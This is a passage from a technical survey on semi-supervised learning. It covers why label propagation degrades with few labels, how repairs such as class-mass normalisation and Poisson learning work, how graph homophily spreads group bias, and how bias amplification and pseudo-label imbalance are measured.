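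Adding unlabeled data can make label propagation worse. In *Statistical Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009) proved that, for data with two or more dimensions, the scores degenerate into an uninformative function if the number of labels stays fixed while the amount of unlabeled data grows.

Calder and colleagues measured the effect on MNIST, averaging over 100 random choices of the labelled images. With one label per digit, label propagation was right about 16% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 69.5% with five labels per digit and around 95% with sixteen. Sixteen labels per digit are only 0.23% of the images, but a walk whose position no longer depends on where it started would meet a label about once in 440 steps. That is within the range of steps over which walks lose this dependence.

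With one label per digit, the scores still held useful information. Images near a labelled "7" scored slightly higher for "7" than other images did, but the constant term hid those differences. When Calder and colleagues subtracted the degree-weighted average from every score before choosing the highest, accuracy rose from 16% to 85.9%.

### Repairs, and what they assume about class sizes

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty had already seen the problem in 2003. When they separated 1,100 images of "1" from 1,100 of "2", most scores were close to 1, so most images went to the class "1". Their repair, class-mass normalisation, rescales the scores to fit a desired share q for class 1. Let M₁ be the sum of u(i) over the unlabelled nodes and M₂ the sum of 1 − u(i). A node goes to class 1 if

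q × u(i)/M₁ > (1 − q) × (1 − u(i))/M₂.

Suppose a pool has 500 members of class 1 that score 0.61 and 500 of class 2 that score 0.59. The usual cut-off of 0.5 puts all of them in class 1. M₁ is 600 and M₂ is 400, so with q = 0.5 the rule moves the cut-off to 0.6 and classifies everyone correctly. But if the developer believes q is 0.55, the cut-off falls to 0.55 and everyone goes to class 1 again, while at q = 0.45 it rises to 0.65 and everyone goes to class 2. Real scores are more spread out, so a mistake about q would move fewer people, but the closer together the scores, the more the result depends on q.

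Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty allowed that share to come from an outside source or be estimated from the labelled set, and they used the estimate in their experiments. They drew their labelled images at random, so the estimate was reasonable. The labelled set in the retinal task is balanced, so the same method would give every disease grade an equal share, whatever the real mix of grades at the clinic.

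Poisson learning, the method that Calder and colleagues proposed, changes how the labels enter the graph. Labelled nodes no longer have fixed scores. Instead, each one adds its label minus the average label ȳ, as a source of a fixed size:

Σⱼ w(i,j) × (u(i) − u(j)) = y(i) − ȳ at labelled nodes, and 0 at unlabelled nodes.

The walks now run in the other direction, starting at the labelled nodes and carrying their labels, and each node accumulates the labels that reach it. Labels that arrive early come mostly from nearby. Those that arrive late are a mixture of all the labels, regardless of where the node is, and subtracting ȳ cancels them out. Every labelled node sends out the same amount whatever its degree, so the node with degree 12 no longer has a built-in advantage over the node with degree 8.

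The table gives accuracy on MNIST with one label per digit.

| Method | Class sizes it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label propagation | none | 16.1% |
| Label of the nearest labelled node | none | 55.8% |
| Label propagation minus the constant | none | 85.9% |
| Poisson learning | assumes equal | 90.2% |
| PoissonMBO | true sizes | 96.5% |

Poisson learning can multiply each class's score by the class's true share of the data divided by its share of the labelled set. If the true shares are unknown, the method treats them as equal, as Calder and colleagues did in all their tests of it. PoissonMBO also adjusts the boundaries between classes until the predicted class sizes match the true ones. PoissonMBO's advantage therefore comes partly from using the true class sizes, which a developer with an unlabelled pool usually doesn't know.

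The datasets all had balanced classes, so the assumption of equal sizes did no harm. Calder and colleagues also tried unbalanced labelled sets, giving half of the classes one label each and the rest up to five each. Accuracy was higher than with one label for every class. The experiments did not test a pool in which one class is rare, which is the more worrying case for a clinic or a bank.

Nguyen (2022), in *Semi-supervised Learning on Large Graphs*, argues that Poisson learning is an older method, Laplace regularisation, with a particular choice of threshold. Laplace regularisation lets the scores of labelled nodes differ from their labels but penalises the difference. On this view, the new threshold can reduce classification errors but cannot change how well the scores rank members of a class above non-members, and information still fades over large graphs. The jump from 16% to 85.9% after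 a simple subtraction fits this view, since much of the gain came from moving the threshold. The analysis also suggests that if the scores rank the members of one group badly, shifting everyone's scores by the same amount will not fix the ranking.

Wang, Bao and Shi (2024) got similar results in *Interface Laplace Learning*, with accuracies of 16.73% and 90.58% for the two methods. Their own method lets scores jump at the boundary between classes instead of changing smoothly, but it assumes the labelled points lie well inside their classes.

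Some assumptions about classes remain even with more labels. Yamaguchi and Hayashi (2017), in *When Does Label Propagation Fail?*, studied a version of label propagation that gives each node a single class from the start instead of a score. They proved that, under certain conditions, its answer is the most probable labelling for a particular kind of random network. In that network, the classes are equally common and equally densely linked inside, and, for the usual form of the method, nodes link more often within their class than outside it. The theorem doesn't prove that the method does badly when these conditions fail, but experiments on artificial networks supported that inference.

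### When edges follow group lines

*Homophily* is the tendency of similar nodes to link to each other. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) measures it as the share of edges that join nodes with the same label, and notes that label propagation is more reliable when it is high. Sensitive homophily is the share of edges that join members of the same group. *FMP* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports sensitive homophily of 95.30% and 95.06% in two samples of a Slovak social network, with users grouped by region, and 72.37% among basketball players, with players grouped by whether they were American.

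These numbers depend on group sizes and on the attribute. If people linked at random, 50% of links would be within the same group with two equal groups, but 82% would be with a 90:10 split. Yamaguchi and Hayashi mention gender in social networks as a case where links tend to connect people of different genders.

If most edges stay within groups, so do most random walks, and people mainly receive labels from members of their own group. Suppose groups A and B are equally large and half of each is truly positive, but because of how the labelled people were selected, 80% of them are positive in A and 20% in B. In a simplified model of the average scores, the probability that a step of the walk changes group equals the share of edges that run between groups, and the probability that it lands on a labelled person equals the share of people who are labelled.

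| Same-group edges | People with labels | Average score in A | Average score in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 72% | 10% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 95% | 10% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.48 |

With random links, the uneven choice of labels has no effect on the average scores. With 95% same-group edges and labels for 10% of people, the groups' average scores differ by 28 points. Reducing the labels to 1% narrows this gap to five points but does not make the predictions fairer. If walks mix well inside each group, individual scores lie close to the group's average, so a cut-off of 0.5 makes almost everyone in A positive and almost everyone in B negative. The difference between the groups is then close to 100 points in the predictions, compared with 60 in the labelled set and a true difference of zero.

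Class-mass normalisation would not help, because the correct share of the pool, half, is already predicted positive. Subtracting the degree-weighted average would not help either if degrees are equal, because that average is 0.5 for both classes. Both methods correct the class balance over the whole pool, not within each group.

### Adding fairness constraints to label propagation

*Fairness in graph-based semi-supervised learning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) combines label propagation with a fairness-constrained classifier. Label propagation supplies the first pseudo-labels. The method then trains the classifier while limiting the covariance between a person's group and their distance from the decision boundary, updates the pseudo-labels using both the graph and the classifier, rounds them to 0 or 1, and repeats these steps.

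For the constraint on equal rates of positive predictions, each half-step is a convex problem that an algorithm can solve exactly. This does not prove that the final pseudo-labels are fair, because the constraint applies to the classifier and affects the pseudo-labels only indirectly. The published formula for updating the pseudo-labels also seems to contain an error. It adds the logarithms of p and 1 − p, where p is the classifier's probability, but under the stated loss function it should use their difference. As printed, a probability of 0.9 pushes the pseudo-label in the same direction as one of 0.1.

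The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. On passenger records from the Titanic, its gap in positive predictions between men and women was about 8 points, compared with 11 points for a constrained classifier that had the same accuracy but did not use the pool. The accuracy lost by tightening the constraint varied widely. On health records, the strictest setting cut the gap between older and younger patients from 2.07 points to 0.03 and lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 78.6%. On the Titanic data, it cut the gap from 13.7 points to 4.0, but accuracy fell from 72.0% to 64.4%.

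Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also found that the gap tended to shrink as they added unlabelled data. They argue that unlabelled data help fairness because they contain no biased labels. But the pool's pseudo-labels come from the labelled set, and if that set is skewed, as in the example of groups A and B, label propagation can spread the skew to the pool. The researchers drew the labelled set, the pool and the test set at random from the same data, so they did not test this case.

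Editing the starting labels can also correct the bias. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos (2023), in *Graph Neural Network Surrogates of Fair Graph Filtering*, studied graph filters, which spread starting values along edges much as label propagation does. In their example, a filter recommends a community to users of a social network, and men can receive higher scores on average if the known members are mostly men and few edges join men to women. Their method keeps the filter unchanged and trains a small neural network to edit the starting values, so that the final scores come closer to parity between the groups while staying near the originals. They proved that such edits can reach a local optimum, which may not be the best solution. On five real graphs and with eight filters, the method did as well as the alternatives or better.

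### Graph neural networks

Graph neural networks also pass information along edges, but they differ from label propagation, which spreads the labels themselves and has no weights to train. A graph neural network spreads each node's features, such as a person's age or interests, and learns from the labels how to transform them. Each layer mixes a node's features with its neighbours', a step called message passing. The results below support the idea that same-group links can amplify bias, but they are not theorems about label propagation.

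Jiang and colleagues analysed one round of such averaging on a random graph with two groups. Averaging brings the groups' mean features closer together, which should make the groups harder to tell apart. It also makes the members of each group more alike, which has the opposite effect. For groups of equal size in a large graph, their condition for bias to grow is roughly

(2h − 1)² × number of connections > 1,

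where h is the sensitive homophily and each node counts as one of its own connections. At h = 0.95, two connections are enough. At h = 0.7, it takes seven.

The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so bias could grow in other cases too. It is also about an upper limit on how much the features reveal about a person's group, so it does not prove that predictions become less equal. In the simulations, though, the gap in positive predictions generally grew with homophily.

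Results on real data were mixed. On the two social network samples, a network that ignored the edges had gaps of 1.61 and 1.53 points in positive predictions between regions. Four graph neural networks had larger gaps, from 2.39 to 4.81 points on the first sample and from 1.98 to 3.71 on the second. On the basketball data, the network that ignored the edges had a gap of 22.4 points, and the others had gaps of 20.1 to 26.5. Each figure is an average of five runs, and some results varied a great deal between runs.

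*Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) argues, but does not prove, that repeated message passing can build group information into a node's representation even when group membership is not one of the node's features. *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness* (2024) finds, under simplifying assumptions, that two people with the same true label but from different groups can receive different predictions if their neighbourhoods have a level of homophily that is rare in the training set. An average over the whole graph would hide such cases.

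Fair message passing (FMP), a method by Jiang and colleagues, changes the averaging itself by adding a penalty for differences between the groups' average predicted probabilities. In experiments, it reduced the gaps on the social network samples to 0.81 and 0.66 points, with accuracy close to that of the network without edges, but the gap among basketball players was still 18.9 points. According to *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026), it is unclear whether FMP's algorithm reaches the best solution to its own optimization problem, because the penalty is not convex.

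FairProp replaces the penalty with a convex constraint. A network first computes a representation of each node from its features alone. The method then repeatedly averages these representations over the graph, adjusting them after each round so that the groups' means are within a chosen distance of each other, which can be zero. Kariotakis and Konar proved that this process converges to the unique best solution of the constrained averaging problem. The proof does not cover the training of the network.

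They also proved limits on the resulting gaps. For predictions of a quantity such as income, equal group means in the last layer guarantee equal average predictions. For classification, the limit also depends on how much members vary within each group, and it applies to average probabilities, not final decisions. If everyone in group A has a probability of 0.6, while half of group B has 0.9 and the other half 0.3, the averages are equal, but a cut-off of 0.5 accepts all of group A and only half of group B.

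## How amplification is measured

Researchers can measure bias amplification in semi-supervised learning against at least four sensible reference points, and a model that looks harmful against one can look harmless against another.

### Choosing the reference

In an invented example, a photo-tagging model has a labelled set in which 60% of the photographs that people tagged "childcare" show women. Among the new photographs that the model tags "childcare", 66% show women for the labels-only baseline and 74% after semi-supervised training.

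The total amplification, measured against the labelled set, is 14 points. Ordinary training on the labelled set produced 6 of these points, and the step that uses unlabelled data produced the other 8. Reporting both the 14 and the 8 shows how much the unlabelled data contributed without leaving out the rest of the amplification, which users will still see. This split is valid only if the semi-supervised model and the model trained only on labelled data have the same architecture, labelled examples and test photographs.

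Suppose people label a random sample of the pool and another of the target data. They find that women appear in 68% of the true "childcare" photographs in the pool sample and 70% of those in the target sample.

| Reference | Share showing women | Final model (74%) minus reference |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled set | 60% | 14 points |
| Labels-only baseline | 66% | 8 points |
| True rate in the pool | 68% | 6 points |
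| True rate in the target data | 70% | 4 points |

Against the target data, the baseline was 4 points too low and the final model is 4 points too high, so the pool replaced one error with another of the same size. If the true rate had been 74%, the final model's share would have been exactly right, and the 14 points would show only that the labelled set was unrepresentative. Deployment decisions should be based on comparison with the target data, while comparison with the labels-only baseline shows the pool's effect.

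Wang and Russakovsky (2021) showed in *Directional Bias Amplification* how much the choice of reference can matter. They had a language model fill in blanks in sentences about occupations, and scored how far its pronouns exaggerated the link between gender and occupation. The same outputs scored 0.137 with equal use of "he" and "she" as the reference, 0.037 with English Wikipedia, and −0.125 with US labour statistics. The negative score would mean that the model weakens the link.

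The training data are a particularly poor reference under distribution shift. Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, trained models on images of digits whose colours were strongly associated with the digit. At the strongest association, an ordinary model reached 25.5% accuracy on an unbiased test and their own model reached 74.6%. A measure that used the training set as its reference, however, scored the ordinary model 14.5 and theirs 26.7, where higher means more amplification. A model that ignores colour makes predictions unlike the training data, and this difference raised its score.

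They proposed comparing predicted shares with the true shares in the test set instead, which separates the model's errors from the shift. Their score weights each gap by 1/√n, where n is the number of test examples with the attribute. This makes the score harder to interpret than the plain gap. The 4-point gap in the childcare example would contribute 0.004 with 100 test photographs and 0.0004 with 10,000, although the model is equally wrong in both cases.

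Amplification is also hard to measure in large pretrained models, because their skews may come from data that the developer never saw. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) compared captions from 13 models with human-written captions. Three of the models had not trained on those human captions, so the researchers described those models' scores as differences in bias rather than amplification. A label-efficient model built on a pretrained one needs the same caution. Comparing it with a labels-only baseline that starts from the same pretrained model at least holds the pretrained model's influence fixed.

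### Counting co-occurrences

The best-known measure comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. For an activity and a group, it uses the group's share of the activity's images:

share = images showing the activity and the group / images showing the activity and any group.

In Zhao and colleagues' training data, women were the cooks in 67% of the cooking images. In the trained model's predictions for new images, the figure was 84%, an amplification of 17 percentage points. To summarise a whole dataset, they averaged these changes over the pairs of activity and group in which the group had more than an equal share of the training images (over 50%, for two groups). The average was 5.0 points, and 7.2 points for activities in which the group's training share was above 70%.

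The measure needs no true labels for the new images, so it is convenient for an unlabelled pool. But it assumes the new images are distributed like the training images. If women really did the cooking in 84% of the new images, the measured amplification would still be 17 points.

Measured amplification also depends on the cut-off at which a probability becomes a prediction. Wang and Russakovsky reanalysed the 2017 results for everyday objects, where the average amplification was 0.040. The model had predicted "man" for 75.6% of the images, compared with a true share of 71.2%. When they moved the cut-off so that the two shares matched, amplification fell to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' correction, which constrains the gender ratios across the whole test set, had only reduced it to 0.021. It is therefore worth checking whether a different cut-off removes amplification before attributing it to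 a pool.

The measure can even have the wrong sign when groups differ in size. In an example from Wang and Russakovsky, 30 of the 90 members of group 1 have the label, as do 20 of the 30 members of group 2. The label is twice as common in group 2 (67% against 33%), but the measure counts it as typical of group 1, which supplies 30 of the 50 labelled cases. A model that gives the label to everyone in group 2 and nobody in group 1 exaggerates the real difference as much as possible. Yet group 1's share of the labelled cases drops from 60% to zero, so the measure is −0.6, which would indicate a large reduction in bias. Something similar happened with ovens in the real data. Men appeared in 56% of the oven images, but only because the dataset had about 2.5 times as many men as women.

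Equally bad errors can also get very different scores. Suppose two groups have 50 members each, and the label is true for 40 people in group 1 and 10 in group 2. A model that wrongly removes the label from the 10 people in group 2 scores 0.2, while a model that wrongly adds it to the other 10 people in group 1 scores 0.033. Each model makes ten errors and widens the gap between the groups' rates from 60 to 80 percentage points.

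When a model predicts both the activity and the person's gender, the measure does not show which prediction went wrong. For example, men's share of the keyboard images rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. The problem was in the gender predictions, not that the model predicted keyboards too often for men. It labeled the person a man in 78% of the keyboard images instead of 70%, and it found keyboards in only 0.20% of the men's images, against a true 0.32%.

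### Directional amplification

Wang and Russakovsky repaired these three faults by conditioning on the group. For each group and label, they compute

change = rate at which the model gives the group the label − rate at which the group truly has it.

An increase counts as amplification if the pair occurs together more often than chance would predict, and a decrease counts if it occurs less often. The score is the average over all pairs. In the example with 90 and 30 people, group 1's rate falls from 33% to zero and group 2's rises from 67% to 100%. Both changes widen the existing gap, so the score is 0.33, whereas the older measure gave −0.6. The two models with ten errors each now score 0.1.

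A separate score measures the reverse effect, that of the activity on the predicted gender. Wang and Russakovsky tested the pair of scores by hiding more and more of the person in each image. The effect of gender on the predicted objects fell from 0.001 to −0.005, while the effect of objects on the predicted gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049, because the model had to guess gender from the surroundings when less of the person was visible. The older measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, which could be misread as a sign that hiding people's gender made the model more biased. A developer who doesn't need to predict gender can remove the amplification from objects to gender by not predicting it.

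Rates can match while individual predictions are wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, adapted the directional measure to automated exam scoring and showed what it is made of. They compare the gap in high scores between fluent English speakers and English learners in the model's output with the same gap in the human scores. The amplification equals

(false high scores for fluent speakers − false high scores for learners) + (missed high scores for learners − missed high scores for fluent speakers),

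with each term a percentage of that group. Suppose that 20% of fluent speakers and 4% of learners deserve a high score. The model wrongly gives one to 3% of fluent speakers and 0.5% of learners, and misses 2% of each group. It then awards high scores to 21% and 2.5%, and the gap grows from 16 points to 18.5. But it has also missed half of the learners who deserved a high score and only a tenth of the fluent speakers who did, which the figure of 2.5 points hardly conveys. If the model had given false high scores to 2% of learners, their overall rate would have been exactly right, with half of the deserving learners still missed.

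The measure also depends on the labels being correct, so a low score is reassuring only if they are. Wang and Russakovsky found amplification close to zero at almost every threshold for COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, even though the rate of false alarms differed greatly between the two racial groups they compared. The labels in such data typically come from arrest records, which reflect the biases of past policing, and a model that reproduces those labels accurately shows no amplification.

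### Balanced data and predictability

Both measures fail when the data are balanced. Suppose a developer selects cooking images so that half show women, but most of the women wear hairnets and most of the men don't. Nobody has annotated the hairnets, so the dataset looks balanced, but a model can still learn to associate them with women and cooking. The directional measure is then zero, because no pair is over-represented and the changes cancel out.

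Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, measure predictability instead. They train a small extra model, the attacker, to guess the label from the group. It does this once for the true labels and once for the predictions of the model under study. If Q is the attacker's accuracy, then

DPA = (Q on predictions − Q on true labels) / (Q on predictions + Q on true labels).

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a positive value means that group membership has become a better predictor of the label. Before comparing the true labels with the predictions, the method randomly flips true labels until they are as inaccurate as the predictions, so that ordinary errors are not mistaken for a reduction in bias.

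Tokas and colleagues ran one experiment on a balanced version of the COMPAS data, with 874 people in each combination of two racial groups and two outcomes (rearrested within two years or not). Race doesn't help predict the true outcome in these data, so an attacker guessing it from race is right 50% of the time. A decision tree trained on the data predicted rearrest for 34.5% of white people and 45.8% of Black people. The attacker's best guess for either group is therefore "no rearrest", which matches 59.9% of the predictions. With accuracy as Q, DPA is (59.9 − 50)/(59.9 + 50) = 0.09. They reported 0.100, using a small neural network as the attacker, and the directional measure was zero.

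An attacker that ignored race and always guessed "no rearrest" would also be right 59.9% of the time. On these counts, the score reflects the model's overall tendency to predict no rearrest. It would be just as high if the model had predicted rearrest for 40.1% of each group, so it does not capture the 11-point gap between them. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. If 50 of 200 men and 25 of 100 women get a job, the directional measure treats the data as unbiased because the hiring rates are equal, but DPA does not because the counts are unequal. They recommend the directional measure for such cases.

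DPA did better with images. On a balanced set of activity images, it was the only one of the measures that ranked nine models in the same order as a separate test of how strongly gender influenced their predictions. It is still a single figure for the whole dataset, so amplification for one activity can cancel out a reduction for another, and it is best reported with each group's plain rates.

### Shares of pseudo-labels

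With semi-supervised learning, a developer can check for amplification before training the final model by comparing the class shares of the pseudo-labels with the true class shares. Suppose that the eyes in a pool are 80% healthy, 15% mildly diseased and 5% severely diseased, but the pseudo-label shares are 88%, 10% and 2%. The gaps are 8, 5 and 3 points. Half their sum is 8 points, so at least 8% of the pseudo-labels must be wrong.

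The real share can be much larger, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A single total also understates the effect on rare classes such as "severe", which gets only 40% of the pseudo-labels it should have in this pool. If a confidence threshold discards part of the pool, the lower limit no longer holds, because selection also shifts the shares.

The main obstacle is that nobody knows the true shares. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) describes a method that doesn't need them. It keeps a running average of the model's predicted probabilities for each class, starting from equal shares, and lowers the scores of classes with a high average before it assigns pseudo-labels. This can counter the model's bias toward easy classes, which can come to dominate the pseudo-labels even when the training data are balanced, according to *ProMix* (2022). But a running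 average cannot distinguish a class that the model predicts too often from one that is common. In the example, the method would lower the scores for "healthy" whether 80% or 88% of the eyes were healthy. Measuring the gap requires human labels for a random sample of the pool.

### Accuracy by group

The measures so far track which labels a model gives to whom. Accuracy by group tracks how often it is right. Suppose that semi-supervised training raises accuracy from 60% to 75% for group A and lowers it from 40% to 36% for group B. Two common summaries are

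- the ratio of the lowest group accuracy to the highest, which falls from 40/60 = 0.67 to 36/75 = 0.48
- worst-group accuracy, which falls from 40% to 36%.

The ratio of group B's accuracy to group A's can improve without either group gaining. If group A's accuracy dropped to 50% and group B's stayed at 40%, the ratio would rise to 0.80. Worst-group accuracy avoids that problem but ignores every group above the minimum. If group B rose from 40% to 45% while a third group fell from 70% to 45%, worst-group accuracy would still rise by 5 points.

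Both summaries exaggerate disparities when groups are small, because the highest and lowest accuracies are partly due to chance. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time for each of ten groups, and each group has 25 test examples. Each group's measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of 8 points, and the gap between the best and worst groups averages about 25 points, even though the true gap is zero. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that every summary of group differences they examined is biased upwards. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) reports that estimates from small labelled samples are often two or three times the true difference, or more.

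Lum and colleagues recommend the variance of accuracy across groups, because its statistical bias is easy to calculate. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance, which an analyst can estimate and subtract. Bootstrapping, the usual way to get error bars, resamples the test set with replacement. This adds more noise, so intervals for the uncorrected measures often miss the true value. Lum and colleagues correct for this noise too. On a standard dataset for predicting income, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not.

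### The benefit ratio

None of these summaries says how much a group could have gained from the pool. Zhu and colleagues designed the benefit ratio for this purpose. It compares the labels-only baseline and the semi-supervised model with an ideal model, which has true labels for everything. For each group,

benefit ratio = (semi-supervised accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (ideal accuracy − baseline accuracy).

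| Group | Baseline | Semi-supervised | Ideal | Benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% | 90% | 15/30 = 0.5 |
| B | 40% | 36% | 80% | −4/40 = −0.1 |

The ratio is a group's accuracy gain from the unlabelled pool divided by the gain it would get if the pool were fully labelled. Group A got half the gain that full labelling would have given it. Group B lost accuracy, although full labelling would have doubled its accuracy. A ratio of 1 means that the pool was as useful as full labelling, and ratios above 1 can occur.

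Zhu and colleagues call a method fair if every group has the same ratio. A method can meet this definition and still serve some groups better than others. If group B had reached 60%, its ratio would also be 0.5, but it would still be 15 points behind group A.

Replacing each accuracy in the ratio with the matching error bound from their theory gives approximately 1 − (share of wrong labels / reduction in sampling error). For the two groups in the earlier example, where sampling error fell by 36.3 points, this gives 1 − 9.5/36.3 = 0.74 for the group with the better baseline and 1 − 38/36.3 = −0.05 for the other. These figures have the same weaknesses as the bounds, so they are better for explaining why the ratio differs between groups than for predicting it.

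The main practical limit is that the ideal model needs labels for the whole pool, which someone who chose semi-supervised learning because labels were expensive does not have. Zhu and colleagues suggest using outside knowledge to estimate the highest accuracy each group could reach, but an error in that estimate changes the ratio. If the estimate for group A were 80% instead of 90%, the group's ratio would be 0.75. The measure therefore suits research on fully labelled benchmarks, where a researcher can hide the labels and restore them for the comparison.

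The ratio is also unstable when the possible gain is small. In the sky-image experiments, the possible gain was half a point, so a change of that size in the semi-supervised model's accuracy, which could easily be noise, would move the ratio from 0 to 1. If the ideal model happens to score below the baseline, the ratio's sign flips and a gain appears as a loss. Reporting the three accuracies next to the ratio prevents most misunderstandings.

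### Why pseudo-labels cannot check themselves

When human labels are scarce, using the pseudo-labelled pool as a test set can hide a gap in accuracy between groups. Suppose that, in a two-class task, the pseudo-labels are wrong for 10% of group A and 40% of group B, and the final model reproduces 98% of them in each group. Its measured accuracy is 98% for both groups, so the ratio of lowest to highest accuracy is 1. If the model's departures from the pseudo-labels are unrelated to the errors in them, its true accuracy is about 88% for group A and 60% for group B, a ratio of 0.67.

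The comparison measures agreement between two models, one of which learned from the other. Amplification measures fail in the same way when they use pseudo-labels as the reference. In the childcare example, if the baseline's pseudo-labels put women at 66% and the final model also gave 66%, the amplification relative to the pseudo-labels would be zero. This measure would miss the 6 points that the baseline added to the labelled set's 60%.

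Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei (2022) point out in *Don't fear the unlabelled* that most semi-supervised methods minimise a biased estimate of error, and that adding more data does not remove the bias. Training loss on the unlabelled pool can therefore fall while true error rises.

The unlabelled pool can still be useful for measurement if it is combined with human labels. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) uses the labelled examples to learn, within each group, how the true outcome depends on the model's score and other recorded information. It then estimates the missing outcomes and averages them over the group's unlabelled examples. This can give a more precise estimate than the labelled examples alone, and the gain depends on how good the estimated outcomes are. The method requires a record of each unlabelled person's group.

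Like the corrected training loss described earlier, such estimates can go wrong if the class mix differs between the labelled set and the pool. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) examines this problem for language models that grade other models' answers. Suppose a model detects 80% of severe cases and raises a false alarm for 5% of the others. In a labelled set that is half severe, a "severe" pseudo-label is right 94% of the time. In a pool where 10% of the eyes are severe, the model labels 12.5% of them severe, and only 64% of those labels are right. If only the class mix has changed, the detection and false-alarm rates still apply to the pool and can be used to recover the true share: (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 10%. If the model also makes different errors on the pool, no correction based on the labelled set is safe.

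### Why one training run is not enough

Random variation in training affects measures of group differences more than it affects average accuracy. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained the same small network 50 times to predict income from census data. Overall performance barely changed between runs, but the gap between men and women in true-positive and false-positive rates varied widely, including in runs that used methods designed to reduce the gap.

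Most of the variation came from the order in which the network saw the training examples. When Ganesh and colleagues fixed that order and changed only the starting weights, the variation dropped sharply. Predictions for under-represented groups were the least stable and depended strongly on the last few updates. A specially arranged order could change group accuracies within a single pass through the data, with little effect on overall performance. A developer who reports one run may therefore be reporting a chance result, and a dishonest developer could choose the run that looked best.

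Variation between runs could explain the 8 points that the pool seemed to add in the childcare example. If the share of women varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between one baseline run and one semi-supervised run has a standard deviation of about 7 points. With five runs of each model, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages is about 3 points, and 8 points is much harder to attribute to chance. Wang and Russakovsky argued for confidence intervals for the same reason. Over five runs, they could not rank three model architectures by amplification, but they could show that a stronger imbalance in the data changed it. Of 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported results without error bars.

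Repeating runs of large models takes a lot of compute. Ganesh and colleagues found that the variation between passes through the data in one run, after accuracy has settled, is a good proxy for the variation between runs. But their networks trained on ordinary labels. In self-training, a chance difference in the first round of pseudo-labels can affect every later round, so a single run may understate the uncertainty. The choice of labelled examples adds further uncertainty, as the FixMatch experiment with ten labels showed, so repeated runs should vary that choice too.

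## Controlled experiments on skewed classes

In a controlled experiment, the researcher starts with a fully labelled dataset and hides most of the labels. They can then choose the skew, count the wrong pseudo-labels and repeat the experiment with a different pool.

### The standard design

Kim, Hur and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning*, used a design that many later studies share. They ranked the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and deleted images so that each class was smaller than the one before by a constant factor:

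images in class k = images in class 1 × γ^(−(k − 1)/9).

The imbalance ratio γ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. With γ = 100, the largest class has 1,500 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled images, and the smallest has 15 labelled and 30 unlabelled.

The test set stays balanced, so every class counts equally. Kim and colleagues reported two summaries of recall, the share of a class's images that the model labels correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average recall over the classes. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten recalls, so one class with low recall reduces it sharply. For example, two classes with recalls of 90% and 10% have an average of 50% but a geometric mean of 30%.

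The unlabelled pool can have the same skew as the labelled set, classes of equal size, or the reverse skew, in which the rarest labelled class is the most common in the pool. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2023) uses these three cases. *SimPro* (2024) adds two more, in which the largest classes in the pool are either the mid-sized classes of the labelled set or its most and least common classes.

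### How pseudo-labels drift towards common classes

In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, the largest class in the unlabeled pool was 150 times the size of the smallest. MixMatch's pseudo-labels for the same pool had a ratio of 1,046. At that ratio, if the largest class had received 3,000 pseudo-labels, matching its true size, the smallest would have received about three instead of 20.

The table shows recall on the balanced test set when the labelled set and the pool both had a ratio of 150. Mean Teacher is an older method that trains a model to agree with an average of its earlier versions.

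| Method | Balanced accuracy | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Labels-only baseline | 55.6% | 44.0% |
| Mean Teacher | 54.5% | 39.8% |
| MixMatch | 62.5% | 42.5% |
| FixMatch | 68.4% | 59.9% |

MixMatch raised average recall by almost seven points, but its geometric mean fell by 1.5 points. That fall is about as large as the variation between runs, so the safer conclusion is that most of the gain went to the common classes. Mean Teacher's 4.2-point fall in geometric mean is less likely to be due to chance. FixMatch improved both measures, so a skewed pool doesn't always hurt rare classes.

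*CReST* (2021) reports that FixMatch's predictions for rare classes have low recall but high precision. FixMatch seldom gives an image a rare label, but it is usually right when it does. CReST therefore adds pseudo-labels for rare classes to the training set at a higher rate than those for common classes. It uses the labelled set to decide which classes are rare, so it cannot identify them when the labelled set is balanced.

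Adding images of the rare classes to the unlabelled pool can make a model less accurate. Kim and colleagues kept the labelled set at an imbalance ratio of 100 and made the pool balanced, which gave the rarest class 3,000 pool images instead of 30. MixMatch's balanced accuracy fell from 64.8% to 41.5%, far below the labels-only baseline of 58.8%, and its geometric mean was only 12.0%. FixMatch's balanced accuracy fell less, from 71.5% to 68.9%, but its geometric mean fell from 66.8% to 42.8%. Both models had learned from the labelled set to favour the common classes, so they assigned many of the new images to those classes.

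### Lopsided pseudo-labels from balanced data

Pseudo-labels can be skewed even when the data is balanced. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* trained FixMatch on balanced CIFAR-10 with four labeled examples per class. The pseudo-labels were badly unbalanced early in training and stayed unbalanced throughout.

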